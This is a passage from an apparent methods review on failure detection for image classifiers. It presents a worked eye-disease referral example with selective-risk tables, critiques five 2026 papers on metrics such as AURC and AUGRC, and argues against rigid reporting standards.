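| Purpose and label | Refer photographs that the classifier gets wrong; failure label |
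| Score | Largest class probability after averaging 30 dropout runs |
| Baseline | Softmax from one ordinary run of the same network, in 64-bit precision |
| Tuning data | 2,000 validation photographs from the clinics that supplied the training data; no outliers |
| Threshold | Set for each score to accept 80% of the validation photographs, then fixed |
| Test data | 5,000 photographs from familiar clinics, 2,000 from a new clinic and 300 of other eye diseases; one per patient |
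| Area metric | AUGRC, calculated from accuracy and failure AUROC; tied pairs count half |
| Training runs | Five; selective risk of the dropout score at familiar clinics ranged from 1.8 to 2.3%; results below are for the run chosen for use before testing |
| Assumed use | 1% of patients have another eye disease; an accepted error costs as much as 20 referrals |

| Result | Familiar clinics, dropout | Familiar clinics, softmax | New clinic, dropout | New clinic, softmax |
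|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 93.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| AUGRC | 0.0097 | 0.0122 | 0.0339 | 0.0380 |
| Coverage | 80.4% | 79.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Errors among accepted predictions | 80 of 4,020 | 112 of 3,980 | 84 of 1,400 | 108 of 1,440 |
| Selective risk (95% interval) | 2.0% (1.6–2.5) | 2.8% (2.3–3.4) | 6.0% (4.9–7.4) | 7.5% (6.2–9.0) |

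The dropout system also accepted 120 of the 300 photographs of other eye diseases, all of them silent failures. Among 10,000 patients at the familiar clinics, 100 would have such a disease. The system would accept 8,000 predictions, including about 198 errors, and refer 2,000 patients. If one error counts as much as 20 referrals, the errors and referrals together equal 5,960 referrals. The total would be 10,000 if every patient were referred and 13,880 if every prediction were accepted. This calculation assumes the specialists make no mistakes.

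The new clinic would have to refer 30 percent of its patients instead of the planned 20 percent, and the error rate among accepted predictions would still be three times as high. A manager could not have calculated either figure from the fall in failure AUROC from 0.86 to 0.80. The clinic should choose a new threshold using its own photographs, or delay using the system.

### A sample of papers from 2026

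Five papers from 2026 illustrate current practice, but they are too few to show how common any habit is. Three, by Chapagai, Albzour and Park and their colleagues, were mentioned earlier. Of the other two, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) introduces CANARY, which combines the softmax baseline with a measure of how unusual an image's features are for its predicted class. *AnomalyClaw* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models to look for anomalies by comparing each picture with normal examples.

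| Paper | What it detects | Main metrics | Intervals or repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues | Wrong findings on chest X-rays | Failure AUROC, AURC | 1,000 resamples of patients |
| Shin and Kim | Errors of ImageNet classifiers | Excess AURC, AUGRC, failure AUROC | Five random splits to tune the score |
| Albzour and Lam | Errors on cervical cells | AURC, accuracy, calibration error | Five cross-validation folds |
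| Park and colleagues | Images of new classes | Outlier AUROC, FPR95 | Three runs, but one on ImageNet-1K |
| Jiang and colleagues | Visual anomalies | Outlier AUROC | 1,000 resamples of test items |

Shin and Kim compared CANARY with the softmax baseline and 18 other scores on five frozen networks. Their main text does not give the networks' accuracy, an error rate at any stated coverage, or the numerical precision of the softmax baseline. Precision could matter because some gains are small. On a vision transformer, for example, CANARY raised the average failure AUROC from 0.8537 to 0.8545.

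That average covers 77 tests, of which 75 use artificial corruptions, so it shows little about the two natural shifts, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Shin and Kim tuned CANARY's settings on clean images, but they chose to compare each image with its predicted class rather than with all the training images partly because this worked better on ImageNet-A. A report on tuning data should include such design choices. ObjectNet is a cleaner test because they held it out. The gain there was about one percentage point for one version of the transformer and about zero for another.

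Shin and Kim also cite FD-Shifts as the reason for using excess AURC as their primary metric, although Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC there and argued against excess AURC. When the classifier is frozen, the choice between the two metrics doesn't affect which confidence score ranks best on any one test, but it does affect comparisons between networks.

Albzour and Lam define their AURC exactly and keep separate images for calibration, but they use no images from another laboratory and don't fix a threshold before testing. They calculate the ensemble's error-free coverage of 72.8 percent from the test results, and they warn against treating it as a validated threshold.

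Park and colleagues averaged three runs on most datasets but had only one network for ImageNet-1K. Their table of measurements on the networks prints "±0.0" for that dataset, where a dash would have been clearer, because a reader could take "±0.0" to mean there was no variation between runs.

The outlier label is appropriate for Jiang and colleagues because their task is anomaly detection. With GPT-5.5, their method raised the average AUROC over 12 datasets by 6.23 percentage points (95 percent interval 4.84 to 7.63). They also report that it takes a little over three model calls per image instead of one.

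### The case against a fixed standard

Meeting a standard that covers every item in the list would take a lot of computing resources. Jaeger and colleagues produced terabytes of output for FD-Shifts, and they limited their search for good settings on two datasets because they lacked computing resources. Chapagai and colleagues computed two of their three kinds of explanation for at most 500 X-rays per site because of the computation required. A rule that requires five training runs would favour large laboratories, and researchers who use a commercial model such as GPT-5.5 cannot retrain it. Stating the number of runs takes no extra computation, so a standard could require researchers to report the number without specifying what it should be.

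Reporting results separately for each shift also means there is often no overall winner. Jaeger and colleagues want a single standardised score, but they also want tests on many kinds of failure, and different methods win on different tests. Averaging the results gives one ranking, but that ranking depends on how many tests of each kind the benchmark includes.

Once a metric becomes standard, researchers have a reason to improve it in ways that do not help users. Luo and colleagues already train language models with a reward based on AURC. A simple target, such as matching or beating the softmax baseline, could be met without any improvement. Shin and Kim emphasise that CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests on excess AURC, but an exact copy of softmax would match it in all 385. They guard against this by also reporting that CANARY was the best of the 20 scores in 308 tests.

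Stating the main metric before seeing the results makes researchers less likely to pick whichever metric favours their method. Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses and their main measure in advance, and labelled later analyses as exploratory. Researchers can still design a method to suit a known metric, so a second measure, such as the error rate at a fixed coverage, remains useful.

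A fixed metric can also become outdated. A standard written in 2022 on the advice of Jaeger and colleagues would have required AURC, which several of the same researchers rejected two years later. AURC and AUGRC are designed for systems with one score and one threshold, whereas *From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes systems with two of each. If a standard instead required researchers to define their metric and publish the confidence and correctness of each prediction, others could recalculate old results under a new metric. For a system with two scores, researchers would need to publish both.
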